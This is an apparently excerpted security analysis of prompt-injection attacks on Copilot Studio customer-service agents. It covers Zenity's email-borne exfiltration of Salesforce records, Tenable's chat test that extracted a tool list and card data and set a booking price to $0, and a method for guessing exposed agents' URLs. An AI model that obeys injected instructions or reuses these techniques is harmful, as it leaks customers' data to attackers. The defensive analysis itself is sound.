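Microsoft's July 2025 article divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Classifiers are probabilistic, as is Spotlighting, another Microsoft technique, which lets the outside text reach the model but marks it as untrusted.

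Microsoft describes three ways to do this. A developer can put randomly chosen markers before and after the text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode it in a form the model can decode. With the second method, Anna Berg's question would reach the model as "Whenˆwillˆorderˆ4471ˆarriveˆ?" With all three, the developer also instructs the model not to obey the marked text. Microsoft offers Spotlighting as an option within Prompt Shields, where it uses the encoding method.

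Marking text this way is easiest when the text contains nothing the model should act on. An assistant summarising a web page can ignore every instruction on the page and still write a good summary. A customer-service agent has to act on what customers ask, so the developer has to tell the model to answer customers' questions but not let customers change how it works. Zenity designed its emails to make it hard to tell a question from an attempt to change how the agent works.

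A deterministic defence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the email. If the agent can reply only to the sender's address and look up only the sender's own records, an attacker who convinces the model to send the whole customer list still won't receive it.

Microsoft says in its article that it prefers deterministic defences where possible. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image's web address, Microsoft blocked that method. The company says it also looks for variants of every reported problem and tries to protect against the whole class.

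For Zenity's attack, the equivalent would have been a limit on the email tool's recipients. Nothing that Microsoft or Zenity published suggests that Microsoft introduced one in April 2025. A filter was arguably a reasonable first step, because Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers and can add a filter for every customer at once. Limiting recipients for every existing agent would have broken many that legitimately emailed clients or suppliers. This argument is weaker for new agents, because Microsoft could have restricted recipients by default and let makers loosen the restriction.

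### Can a filter close the hole?

Zenity argues that no filter can block every malicious prompt, because there are too many ways to write the same request. An attacker can change the tone, switch to another language or hide the instruction behind a harmless topic. Zenity compares this to malware, where adding one sample to a list of banned files doesn't protect against the next one.

The comparison works well against a blacklist but is less convincing against a classifier, which can catch rewordings that its developers never saw. However, Zenity needs only the weaker claim that some wordings will always get through, and Microsoft more or less agrees. In its July article, Microsoft calls reliable detection of indirect prompt injection "an open research challenge", and in its guidance it tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed. When it later introduced real-time protection, which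 checks an agent's actions before they run, it acknowledged that the built-in filters might not be enough for organisations with advanced security needs.

The disagreement is really about how much an imperfect filter is worth. Microsoft's answer is that probabilistic defences make an attack more difficult. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and an attacker sends 100 emails. The probability that the filter stops all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

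1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A single malicious email would have had a 1% chance of getting past the filter, so the filter helps against an attacker who tries only once. It helps far less against one who keeps trying, because the chance that at least one email gets through rises to about 95% with 300 emails. A filter that stopped 99.9% of malicious emails would hold that chance to about 10% over 100 emails, so improving a filter that already looks good can still be worthwhile.

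The calculation counts every email that gets past the filter, but an attack succeeds only if the model also follows the email's instruction. If the model does so half the time, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts drops to about 39%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. If the attacker sends the same email 100 times, a classifier will normally give every copy the same score and so block all of them or none, and the attacker's chance of success stays close to 1%. Small changes in wording may not change most of what the classifier responds to. An attacker who knows only one trick could therefore send hundreds of emails without success.

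An attacker who drops the approaches that fail and tries new ones can do much better than 63%. He doesn't have to experiment on the victim, since Copilot Studio is a commercial product and he can build his own copy of a customer-service agent, as Zenity did. He can try different wordings on the copy until one works, so the victim's filter may have to process only one email. That email might still fail, because the victim's agent will have different instructions and tools.

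The 99% is also an average over the attacks the developers used for testing. An attacker will prefer the kinds that filters handle badly. Two recent papers report tests of openly available filters, which did not include Copilot Studio's. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that detection rates varied widely between benchmarks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks adapted to a filter succeeded 28% of the time, although the filter had stopped all the unadapted ones.

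Defenders can also learn from attacks. Microsoft can update its classifier when it finds a new attack, and a company can block an address that keeps sending suspicious emails, but both depend on somebody noticing the attempts. If an attacker practises on his own agent, the victim can't see those attempts, although Microsoft might see an unusual number of blocked injections in the attacker's account.

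An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the filter can reuse it, changing only the part that says which accounts to send. Copying a whole CRM in batches might take 100 emails or more, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice and update the filter. An attacker who wants a single customer's record needs only one email to succeed, and updating the filter afterward would not protect that record.

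A filter is still worth having because it costs the company little and stops careless attackers, including anyone who copies Zenity's published emails word for word. But it gives less protection when attackers can easily keep trying, and here they can send emails for almost nothing and use a language model to reword them as many times as they like. It would be a mistake to rely on the filter to keep an agent with access to every customer account safe.

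### What the fix left unchanged

As far as the public record shows, the April fix did not change how makers set up their agents. A stranger's email could still start an agent if its maker had left the inbox open. In the article confirming the fix, Zenity still advises makers to specify exactly which addresses may trigger an agent, which would be unnecessary if Microsoft had closed inboxes to strangers.

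The agent also kept its maker's access to the CRM, and the model could still set an email's recipient unless the maker had changed the default setting. An injection that got past the new filter could therefore have made the agent email out the same data as in February.

Some of the features Microsoft announced in May 2025 could reduce these risks, but an administrator had to switch them on. One, then in preview, let administrators decide which connectors makers could use in a group of environments. This can stop an employee from connecting Salesforce to an experimental agent, but it doesn't suit an approved customer-service agent, which needs both Salesforce and email to do its job. Microsoft also gave administrators a way to block a custom agent immediately, which helps once they know something has gone wrong.

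How much responsibility Microsoft bears is debatable. On a page promoting its security product for Copilot Studio, Zenity calls the agent it demonstrated at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 "misconfigured" and lists untrusted users and privileged permissions among its faults. A maker who opens an agent to strangers and gives it a powerful login takes a risk. But a support desk has to accept strangers' emails, and Microsoft chose the default that lets the model fill in the recipient. Makers on a low-code platform are often not security specialists, so many will leave the defaults alone.

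### Redmond's assessment and the problem with logs

In July 2025, Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, discussed Zenity's findings in Office 365 for IT Pros. He accepted that the fix worked against the attack as Zenity had described it, but expected attackers to find other wordings. He predicted a "ping-pong contest" between new exploits and Microsoft's fixes.

Redmond blamed the problem partly on agents being "essentially stupid", since they can't tell good users from bad ones or recognize an inappropriate request. This overstates the agent's role a little. A clever human clerk could also send records to the wrong person if they had access to every account, no way to check who was writing and no rule about who may see what.

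He called banning staff from building agents an overreaction. He suggested that companies let only a limited group build them and have someone review each agent before publication. A reviewer who knew about Zenity's attack could check whether strangers can start the agent, what its login can access and who chooses the recipient of its emails. These checks would protect the company against new attack wordings better than another filter would.

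In May 2025, Microsoft made audit logs for injection attempts generally available. They only partly solve Redmond's needle-in-a-haystack problem of finding a leak afterwards, because they cover only the attempts that Microsoft's defences detect. Microsoft also shows makers statistics on prompt attacks, but these count only the attacks it has blocked. Neither record includes an email that the classifier mistakes for an ordinary question, so a count of zero could mean that nobody attacked the agent or that every attack got through.

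To find missed attacks, an administrator has to search the agent's activity records. Those records can look normal because the agent's job includes reading Salesforce and sending email. Microsoft (2026) also warns that misuse within an agent's allowed permissions is difficult to detect with traditional controls.

The search is easier for some agents than for others. Zenity's copy had no reason to write to anyone outside the company, so a list of its outgoing emails would have revealed the Russian webmail address at once. An administrator could also set up an automatic alert for outside recipients. For an agent that also answers customers, the administrator could compare each recipient with the person who wrote in and investigate any mismatch. But an attacker who has the records sent to the address he wrote from would pass that check. To catch him, the administrator would have to check what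 the replies contain, for instance by flagging any with more than one customer's details. By then the attacker would already have the data, because the agent in Zenity's test took only seconds to send it.

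## August to December 2025: exposed agents and a second test

On 6 August 2025, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury and its researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the email attack at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In that attack, from early 2025, a Copilot Studio copy of McKinsey's agent emailed Salesforce records to an outsider. Microsoft had blocked those emails in April, so the attack no longer worked by the time of the talk. Zenity had grouped it with attacks on other AI products, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the programming tool Cursor, under the name AgentFlayer.

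According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), Sharbat told the audience that AI products often filter what goes into the model and what comes out, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". In a support agent, this means there is no filter between the model and Salesforce. If the model issues a call to fetch every account, or fills in a recipient's address, the software carries out the call.

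Bargury advised using "hard boundaries", which are much the same as Microsoft's deterministic defences. He calls classifiers and instructions to the model soft boundaries. On the blog where he also published *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), his summary of the talk, he gives the example of Salesforce's Einstein assistant. Einstein displays CRM records in a fixed part of the screen without its model reading them, so an instruction hidden in a record can't reach the model. He admits that such limits make agents less useful and says that vendors have removed several of them under pressure to win users. A support agent couldn't use Einstein's method on incoming mail, because its model has to read an email to answer it.

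*Major AI agents found vulnerable to hijacking, study finds* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson's statement to the trade site Cybersecurity Dive. The spokesperson thanked Zenity and said that the reported behaviour "is no longer effective" and that Microsoft's Copilot agents have safeguards in place. Zenity agrees that the four emails no longer work. Bargury repeated at Black Hat that rewording would get around the fix, but neither he nor SC Media describes a reworded email that did so.

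### How Zenity counted 3,000 agents

In its press release for the conference, Zenity (2025) reported that more than 3,000 such agents in public use would disclose their internal tools. Two days later, in *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury said Zenity had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell (2025) repeated the higher figure on 18 August in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*.

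The two numbers are consistent, since 3,500 is also over 3,000. The higher number may be the older one, because Bargury introduces his summary as text he had already shared the week before, so the difference doesn't show that 500 more agents appeared in two days.

Bargury says Zenity found the agents with powerpwn, an openly available set of hacking and defence tools. According to the project's page, *Power Pwn*, the toolset's Copilot Studio module looks for "misconfigured Copilot Studio bots exposed to unauthenticated users", meaning agents that will talk to people who haven't signed in. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, published in January 2026, explains how such a search works. This method is probably similar to the one that produced the August figures, but *Agentic Recon* doesn't say they are the same.

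The search relies on the fact that Copilot Studio creates a demo website for each agent, at a web address that an outsider can often guess. The address has three main parts:

- The environment is the workspace that holds the agent. Every company has a default one, and its identifier is the word "default" followed by the company's Microsoft ID. Microsoft's servers give out that ID to anyone who supplies the company's web domain.
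- The prefix is a short code that makers can change but often don't. In its default form it is "cr" followed by three letters or digits.
- The agent's name comes from whatever the maker called it, and many makers choose similar words.

With 26 letters and 10 digits, the default prefix has

36 × 36 × 36 = 46,656 possible values.

Trying 20 likely names with each prefix would mean checking about 933,000 addresses for one company. At 100 a second, a script would finish in about two hours and 40 minutes. The server's response to each guess shows whether an agent exists at that address and, if so, whether it requires a sign-in.

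Zenity Labs discovered tens of thousands of existing agents this way, but many of them may have required a sign-in, so this number is not directly comparable with the 3,000. In 2024, Bargury said in Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* that a search had found tens of thousands of open Copilot Studio bots. The lower count in 2025 may reflect Microsoft's decision in the meantime to change the default for new agents from public access to a required sign-in. But the two figures are hard to compare, because Zenity may have counted every open agent in 2024 and only those that would reveal their tools in 2025.

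### What the number measures

It isn't clear how Zenity established that over 3,000 agents "can reveal their internal tools". The press release doesn't mention asking each agent, which would be the direct way to find out. In Bargury's summary, an attacker gets an agent to reveal its tools after finding it. The 3,500 could therefore be agents that Zenity found open to the public, and Zenity could have inferred that they reveal their tools after questioning a smaller number.

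Zenity's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* cites a Microsoft figure of over 230,000 organisations using Copilot Studio, which would mean one exposed agent for every 66 organisations. The search would miss agents with unusual names and those outside a company's default environment, so the true number of open agents was probably higher. But staff often use the default environment for experiments, so some of the agents found may have been abandoned trials that weren't connected to company data.

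A list of an agent's tools helps an attacker, as it did in Zenity's second email, but the damage that could follow depends on which tools are listed. If an agent's only tool searches a public page of opening hours, revealing it would do little harm, whereas an agent that lists a Salesforce query and an email tool would be an attractive target. Zenity did not publish how many agents had either of those two tools.

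*Major AI agents found vulnerable to hijacking, study finds* wrongly reports that CRM databases leaked from over 3,000 agents. Zenity extracted CRM records from one agent, which it had built itself, and Mitchell notes that this agent was connected to a Salesforce sandbox, a separate testing environment. The mistake is easy to make from the press release, which gives the count of agents immediately after the claim about leaked CRM databases and refers to "these agents". SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* also mentions the 3,000 in the same sentence as the hijacked agent, but describes them only as agents that engage with the internet.

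Mitchell's own statement that the 3,500 agents "remain wide open to similar prompt injections" also goes beyond what Zenity had shown. It might be true of many of them, but Zenity would have had to try an injection on each agent to know, and testing other people's systems that way would have raised legal and ethical problems.

Zenity Labs is more careful in *Agentic Recon*, which says that finding a public agent isn't necessarily evidence of a vulnerability. A company may want the public to use its agent. The article also reports that Zenity found a Fortune 500 company's confidential document in a public agent. It explains that such leaks can happen when a maker uploads a file directly to an agent and doesn't require users to sign in, because anyone who finds the agent can then ask for the file's contents.

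### Public chat and email are different ways in

The search finds agents that outsiders can chat with on a web page, but Zenity's demonstration agent received its instructions by email. The search wouldn't count an agent as open if it only monitored an inbox and required a sign-in for chat, so the 3,000 figure can't be used to estimate how many companies had an agent like the one Zenity attacked.

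Zenity itself blurs this distinction in *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue*, a post promoting its security product for Copilot Studio, which describes the Black Hat agent as "accepting unauthenticated chat inputs". But Zenity Labs describes an agent that started when email arrived in an inbox, and SC Media's report from the conference supports that account. It describes Sharbat sending a sequence of emails with his instructions in the message bodies and receiving the data in reply. The product post also uses an email attack as its example scenario, so its line about chat is probably loose wording. The agent may also have had an open chat channel, but the reported attack didn't use it.

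A company can keep outsiders from using an agent's public chat by requiring users to sign in, which suits an agent for staff. That setting doesn't restrict who can reach the agent by email, because Anna Berg's email starts the agent without her signing in.

In a chat, the agent's answer appears on the attacker's screen, so the attack doesn't need an email tool, and limiting whom the agent can email wouldn't stop it. The attacker also sees any refusal immediately and can try again. In an attack by email, the agent has to write back to the attacker, and a company can restrict which addresses it writes to.

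Security researchers call the chat version a direct prompt injection because the attacker types the instruction to the agent as its user. The second published test of a Copilot Studio customer agent in 2025 used this method.

### Tenable's travel agent

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), which the security company Tenable published on 11 December, describes a travel-booking agent that Tenable built for the test. The agent's data, invented customers and their credit card details, was stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists. Customers could use the agent to book a trip, get a summary of it, or change details such as the dates and the number of guests. For these tasks, the agent used three SharePoint tools, "create item", "get item" and "update item". It also had a knowledge source listing the prices of extras, such as a spa day. Tenable gave the agent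 restrictive instructions.

The tester first asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to answer. The tester then asked for the name and description of every action, placing the request under the words "Here are your AGENT INSTRUCTIONS", and the agent listed them all.

Tenable's second message is close to Zenity's second email, which also presented a request for the tool list as part of the agent's own instructions. Tenable calls its wording a variant of a known prompt injection. By the time Tenable published, Microsoft had been blocking Zenity's version for more than seven months. Tenable's result shows that a slightly reworded version of a known attack could still get past the protections on a Copilot Studio agent. It doesn't prove that the April filter had failed on email, because Tenable typed its message into a chat and Microsoft may screen chat and email differently.

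Next, the tester asked for the details of reservations 23 to 25. Tenable had given the agent the tool "get item" rather than "get items", expecting this to let a customer see only one reservation at a time. The agent called "get item" once for each reservation and put the results in a single reply, including the customers' credit card information.

"Get item" worked correctly, returning one record per call. Tenable wrongly assumed that a limit on each call would also limit how many records a conversation could return. The planner can include the same tool several times in one plan, which is useful when a family wants to see two bookings.

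The main problem was that the agent didn't check whether the person asking had made the reservation. Even with a strict limit of one call per message, someone could have asked for number 23, then 24, then 25, though the copying would have been slower.

Consecutive reservation numbers made this even easier. If the company had used random codes of six letters and digits, as airlines do, there would have been 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes. With 10,000 reservations, a random guess would find a real one about once in 218,000 tries. Random codes would be considerably safer, but they can leak through forwarded emails. It is safer still to have a program match each reservation to a signed-in customer before the agent sees it.

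Tenable's account of the card leak describes an ordinary request with "no tricks, no hacks", although its title attributes the leak to prompt injection. The message contained no false instructions or attempts to override anything. A perfect injection filter would have let it through, because requests for reservation details are routine for a travel agent.

The agent exposed card details because it had permission to read every reservation, and nothing in its set-up connected a reservation with the person entitled to see it. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* places the vulnerability in how the agent interprets language rather than in the platform's code. That is only partly right for the card details, because the agent interpreted the request correctly.

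### A trip for $0

In the last part of the test, Tenable used the agent's "update item" tool, which was meant to let customers change booking details such as dates and guest numbers. The tool could also write to the price field. The tester sent a message telling the agent to change the price, and the agent lowered it from $1,000 to $0. Tenable also describes this message as a prompt injection.

Tenable's attack altered a company's records, whereas Zenity's only copied data. The test stopped at the changed record, so it did not show whether a real customer would have travelled free. A firm that bills straight from the SharePoint list would charge nothing, but one that recalculates the price before taking payment would notice the difference.

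This case is fairly simple to fix because no customer needs to set the price of a holiday. The maker can keep the price field away from the model and have a fixed calculation fill it in. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to the fields it needs, even if that means splitting up a company's data. It also advises companies to map every tool their agents can use and to monitor what the agents do with them.

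Tenable's test adds to Zenity's by showing how a maker can try to restrict an agent and still give it too much access. Tenable chose the narrower of two lookup tools and wrote cautious instructions, but the agent could still read every reservation and change prices. A busy marketing employee at a travel firm could easily do the same. The example is somewhat convenient, though, because Tenable built the agent itself and stored readable card numbers where the agent could fetch them, which the card industry's security rules forbid. A real firm's list might have exposed names and travel dates instead, which would still be a privacy breach but less useful for fraud.

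The test also lacked the two features that made Zenity's attack work remotely, an incoming email that started the agent and a message sent to an outside address. The tester typed into a chat and read the card details there. But if a shop's email agent used the same weak lookup for orders that Tenable's agent used for reservations, a stranger could ask about orders 4470 to 4480 and receive Anna Berg's details among the rest, even if the agent could reply only to the sender.

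### Have criminals used this route?

Zenity and Tenable report no theft from a real organisation by this route, and neither does the press coverage of their tests. Both companies attacked agents they had built themselves. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which reproduces MITRE's catalogue entry on Zenity's attack, still lists the case as an exercise.

Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kilger, went further in the August press release, saying that "attackers are already exploiting these systems in production". He was talking about AI agents in general, and the release names no victim. But Google, whose Gemini assistant Zenity had also attacked, told SecurityWeek that adversarial prompt injection is rarely seen in the wild. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Zenity sells protection against these attacks and Gemini is exposed to them.

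There is weak evidence that criminals do the preliminary work. *Agentic Recon* reports that the operators of AADInternals OSINT, a free service for looking up details of companies' Microsoft accounts, began requiring a sign-in because automated attacks were using it. Attackers could use these details to guess the addresses of agents, but they could also use them for many older kinds of attack.

Criminals wanted the data, but they could steal it without an AI agent. Mitchell describes two such thefts from CRM systems, both disclosed that August. At Workday, attackers contacted employees while posing as colleagues from human resources or IT, and took information from a CRM platform that the news site Bleeping Computer identified as Salesforce. At Google, attackers tricked administrators into installing a malicious copy of Salesforce's tool for moving data in bulk. Thieves who can get the same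 records with a phone call or a fake program have less reason to learn how to manipulate an agent, although that could change as more companies connect agents to their customer data.

The lack of reported cases is also weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because such leaks are hard to spot in the logs. A company that later finds its customer list for sale may never learn how it got out.

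## September 2025 onwards: checks before each action and safer settings

In August 2025, Sharbat told the Black Hat audience that there was no filter between an agent's model and its tools. A month later, Microsoft let Copilot Studio customers add one. The feature, called real-time protection, sends each action an agent plans to a security service, which allows or blocks it before it runs. The service can be Microsoft's own Defender, another vendor's security product or a program the customer has written.

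The public preview began on 4 September 2025, according to Microsoft's release plan, and Microsoft promised that all customers would be able to use it by 10 September. To get the protection, an administrator has to connect the service to each environment, or group of environments, where the company keeps its agents. It works only with agents that use generative orchestration, but that includes every agent with an event trigger.

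### What the security service receives

Suppose Zenity's fourth email, which asked for the company's Salesforce accounts, gets past Microsoft's injection classifier. The planner chooses "Get records" and fills in the inputs. With real-time protection, Copilot Studio sends a request to the security service and waits for an answer before running the tool.

According to Microsoft's developer guide, the request contains the message the agent is working on, the recent chat history and the outputs of any tools that have already run. It also includes the name and description of the planned tool, the values the model has chosen for its inputs, and identifiers for the agent and the trigger. The planner can add a "thought", a short explanation of why it picked this tool. The service replies with true or false in a field called "blockAction", and can give a reason.

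If the service allows the lookup, Salesforce returns the accounts and the planner moves on to the email. Copilot Studio then sends the service a second request, which includes the Salesforce records among the earlier outputs and the Russian webmail address in the "To" field. The service can therefore stop the attack at either step. The second should be easier to catch, because support agents often look up accounts but don't normally email dozens of them to an outside address.

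(Microsoft's announcement describes this a little differently. There, Copilot Studio sends the agent's plan before the agent begins to carry it out. The developer guide has a separate request before every tool call, which is more likely to be right, since a request sent before the first step could not include the outputs of earlier ones.)

In the guide's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer called John Doe. The "To" field holds the customer's correct address, but the BCC field holds "hacker@evil.com". The service blocks the call and gives the BCC address as the reason.

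A company could write that rule itself in a few lines, by comparing every recipient with a list of permitted addresses. The rule would work however the attacker worded the email, so it would be one of the deterministic defences that Microsoft says it prefers. Defender works at least partly like a classifier, so it can miss attacks. *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender* (Cohen, 2025) gives "a known prompt injection pattern" as an example of what makes it block an action. But Defender has more information than a filter that reads only the incoming email, because the request also contains the action that the email led to.

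A rule for a support desk is harder to write than the one in the BCC example. The obvious rule, to allow replies only to the person who wrote in, requires the sender's address. The part of the request that describes the trigger contains only an identifier and the name of the trigger's type, so the company's program would have to find the address in the text of the message, where an attacker can add a false one.

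Real-time protection would also do little to stop Tenable's request for reservations 23 to 25 unless someone had written a rule for it. The service would receive a message with no injected instruction and three "get item" calls, each with a valid reservation number.

### One second to answer

The security service has one second to reply. If it doesn't, the agent by default carries on as if the service had approved the action. According to Microsoft's set-up instructions, an administrator can change this so that the agent stops instead when the service is slow or returns an error.

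Occasional slowness doesn't matter much. Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 emails a day and takes three actions for each, with a check before every action. If one check in 1,000 takes too long, three actions a day go ahead unchecked, and an attacker has no easy way to make sure that one of them is his. An hour-long outage is more serious, because every action in that hour runs unchecked and nobody writing to the support address would notice any difference. With the stricter setting, the same outage stops the agent from answering customers at all, but that is surely the smaller loss if the agent can read the whole CRM.

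When the service blocks an action, the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked. This makes sense in a chat, but an agent started by an email has no user to tell, so if the service wrongly blocks the reply to Anna Berg, she may hear nothing. The company can find the blocked run in the agent's activity history. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender also raises an alert, but only if an administrator has also connected it to Microsoft 365. Defender blocks actions even without that connection.

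Cohen writes that most single alerts need no immediate response, because Defender has already stopped the action. This is reasonable for a real attack, but if Defender has stopped an ordinary customer's question, someone still has to answer it.

The checks also create a privacy risk. To judge whether an agent is about to leak customer records, the service has to receive the message and the outputs of earlier tools, which may include those records. Companies can't choose which data Copilot Studio shares, and Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process or store it in another region. A company that uses Defender keeps the data with a supplier it already has, but choosing another vendor gives one more firm access to its customers' details.

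### The invoice inbox

In January 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers published three scenarios to show what the checks could stop. The first, which is close to Zenity's attack, involves a finance agent at Contoso, the fictional company Microsoft uses in examples. An email to invoice@contoso.com starts the agent, which extracts the payment details, creates or updates a record in the CRM and sends the sender a confirmation. The maker has also uploaded a file of finance policies as a knowledge source so the agent can answer questions about refunds and payment terms. The agent's instructions limit it to invoices and basic finance questions.

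An outside attacker sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions for the agent to search its knowledge for unrelated sensitive information and send what it finds to the attacker's mailbox. The planner treats these instructions as part of the job and adds two steps to its plan, a knowledge search and an email with the results.

Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned action, the search terms, the outputs of earlier steps and the context from the email. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never looks in its knowledge source and has nothing to send. The administrator finds the blocked step in the activity history, and the security team gets an alert marked "informational".

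Defender steps in at the search, which matters because a rule about recipients might not help. This agent is supposed to reply to whoever sent the invoice, and that may be the attacker.

Microsoft's example shows little that an attacker could gain. The only knowledge source Microsoft mentions is the policy file, and a company's refund rules are rarely secret. The danger would be greater if someone had uploaded a price list or a file of suppliers' bank details, or if the hidden instructions had asked for CRM records. The agent in the example has a CRM tool for creating and updating records, but Microsoft doesn't describe one for reading them.

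In the second scenario, an employee plants instructions in a shared document, and the agent reads a confidential file that the employee can't open. Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the contents to an outside address. The file has already reached the model by then, but it has not left the company.

In the third scenario, an attacker questions a public chatbot about its tools and knowledge. Defender detects the questions and blocks the tool calls that follow from them. The attacker may still get the list of tools, because an agent can give it in a chat without calling a tool, as Tenable's agent apparently did. To send the list by email, the agent has to call its email tool, and that call goes to the service first.

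All three scenarios are Microsoft's illustrations of its own product working as intended. Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks it tried, what share Defender caught, or how many harmless actions Defender blocked by mistake. The scenarios show where a check can intervene, but not how often it would catch a reworded version of Zenity's emails. To find out, someone would have to send many such emails to an agent with the protection on and publish the results.

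### Ten common mistakes

A check before each action is most useful when the agent can do more than it should. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers and the Copilot Studio team published a list of ten mistakes they say they repeatedly find in real agents. Microsoft doesn't say how many agents have each mistake.

Some of the mistakes involve access and upkeep. Makers share agents with the whole organisation or let people use them without signing in. Agents keep running after their owners have left, and unused agents and connections stay in place. Other mistakes involve how makers build agents. They write passwords into the agent's logic, or use direct web requests that bypass the controls on Microsoft's ready-made connectors. They also attach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, and then forget about them. Some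 give the agent no instructions, and some let it run on their own login. The remaining mistake, fourth on the list, is building an agent that can leak data by email.

Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent had at least two of the ten, since it ran on its maker's login and could email anyone. Microsoft advises replacing the maker's login with the user's own credentials or a system account where possible. An agent that answers strangers can use only the system account. A company could give the agent its own Salesforce login that can read little beyond orders and delivery dates. Zenity's fourth email would then have returned much less data.

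Microsoft describes the same email weakness that Zenity used, where the model chooses a message's recipient and content. It also describes a case where the maker has deliberately set the agent to email an outside address. Data can then leave the company without anyone checking it, even though nobody has tricked the agent.

Microsoft's table of remedies for this risk lists Defender's real-time protection first, then a control that lets administrators switch off particular connector actions. The simplest remedy appears much later in the article, in a general checklist where Microsoft tells companies to restrict email to approved domains or fixed recipients and to avoid letting the model choose recipients at all. This order suits Microsoft, which sells Defender, but a maker with one agent to protect would do better to start with the checklist.

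A security team can find agents with this problem by using advanced hunting, the part of Defender where analysts search its collected records. Microsoft's folder of ready-made queries for AI agents includes one named "AI Agents – Sending email to AI-controlled input values". It looks for agents that have a tool for sending email and whose makers have left the tool's inputs for the model to fill in. In Zenity's copy, that tool would be "Send an email (V2)", with its "To" field on the default setting.

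The query searches how makers have set up their agents, not the emails the agents have sent, so it is useful before any attack and doesn't rely on logs, where a malicious run can look normal. A company with 300 agents could get a list of the 20 or so that need a closer look without opening each one. A second query, "AI Agents – Sending email to external mailboxes", finds agents set to email outside addresses.

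A match from either query is only a reason to investigate. The first query may return both an agent that emails its users a summary of a public web page and one that can read every customer account. The administrator still has to find out who can start the agent, what its login can access, and whether the model chooses the recipient or only writes the message. A service desk's agent may well always appear in the results, because the model has to write at least the body of each reply.

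### Which settings would have stopped the leak?

Anna Berg's support desk has to answer people it has never heard from. Five kinds of setting could interrupt an attack like Zenity's on the desk's agent, each at a different point.

The earliest check is a list of accepted senders. If the workflow behind the trigger passes on only emails from listed addresses, an unknown attacker's message never reaches the agent, and Zenity's four emails would have had no effect. The check has to be in the workflow because an email containing injected instructions can override a rule in the agent's written instructions.

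This setting is more disruptive for a service desk than any of the others. A company could build the list from the addresses in its CRM, which would let Anna Berg's emails through, but staff would have to answer everyone else. If 300 of the day's 1,000 emails come from new addresses, the agent can't help with any of them, including those from potential customers. The list also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can get onto it by placing a small order.

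If the recipient is fixed in advance, the agent may still fetch the records, but it can't send them to an address given in an incoming email. Zenity's copy could have been limited to the company's own domain without losing any function, and the attacker would then have received no reply, even to the first email.

A support desk needs a different version, in which a formula takes the recipient from the sender field of the original message and the model cannot change it. Anna Berg can then no longer ask the agent to copy in her bookkeeper, so staff have to do it. The maker must also keep the CC and BCC fields out of the model's control, as Microsoft's example with the hidden recipient shows. An attacker who writes from his own mailbox and asks for the customer list will still get the reply.

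A limit on the CRM lookup stops the attacker. Instead of giving the model a general tool like "Get records", the maker builds a fixed flow that takes the sender's address from the email system, finds the matching customer and returns only that customer's orders. The flow accepts a request for order 4471, but it has no input for requesting all accounts. It returns nothing to an attacker unless he is a customer, and then it returns only his own orders.

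The limit works best together with the fixed recipient. If an attacker forged an email that seemed to come from Anna Berg, the flow would look up her orders, but the agent would send the answer to her real address. The attacker would learn nothing unless he could also read her mail. These measures only protect against attackers reading customer records. If the agent can also change a delivery address, a forged email could still send her parcel somewhere else, so the company would need some other proof of who is writing.

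Building the flow takes more work than connecting a ready-made tool, and it will turn away some honest customers. Some people write from a work address about something they ordered with a private one, or ask on behalf of a parent. Several employees of a business customer may also write about the same account. The flow can allow for these employees if the CRM lists them all as contacts, but in the other cases the agent has to ask for more proof or pass the email to a person.

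A limit on the CRM tool also doesn't cover the agent's knowledge sources. With its third email, Zenity got a staff list from an uploaded file without touching Salesforce. The only safe rule for an agent that answers strangers is to upload nothing that the company wouldn't publish. This barely restricts a support desk, because delivery terms and return policies are usually on the company's website.

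Approval by a person comes just before the email goes out. An attentive employee would have stopped all four of Zenity's emails, since each reply was going to a Russian webmail address and contained nothing that a customer would need. But at 30 seconds a message, 1,000 replies take

1,000 × 30 = 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes.

That is more than a full day's work for one person every day, and customers who write at night have to wait until morning. The employee will probably also read the nine-hundredth reply less carefully than the first.

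A company can reduce the time spent on approvals by requiring them only for unusual replies, such as those that go to a new address or contain more than one customer's details. If 5 per cent of 1,000 replies need approval, the employee has 50 to read, which takes 25 minutes. An ordinary program should select these replies, because if the model does it, an attacker can try to manipulate it into skipping approval.

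Administrators control the last kind of setting. A data policy that keeps the Salesforce and email connectors apart would block the attack between the lookup and the reply, but it would also stop the support agent from doing its job. Connector action control, which lets an administrator turn off individual actions within a connector, is more promising. For example, if the email connector has a separate action for replying to a message, an administrator could leave it on and turn off the action that sends email to any address. Every other agent in the environment would lose that action too, so the company would want to give the support agent its own environment.

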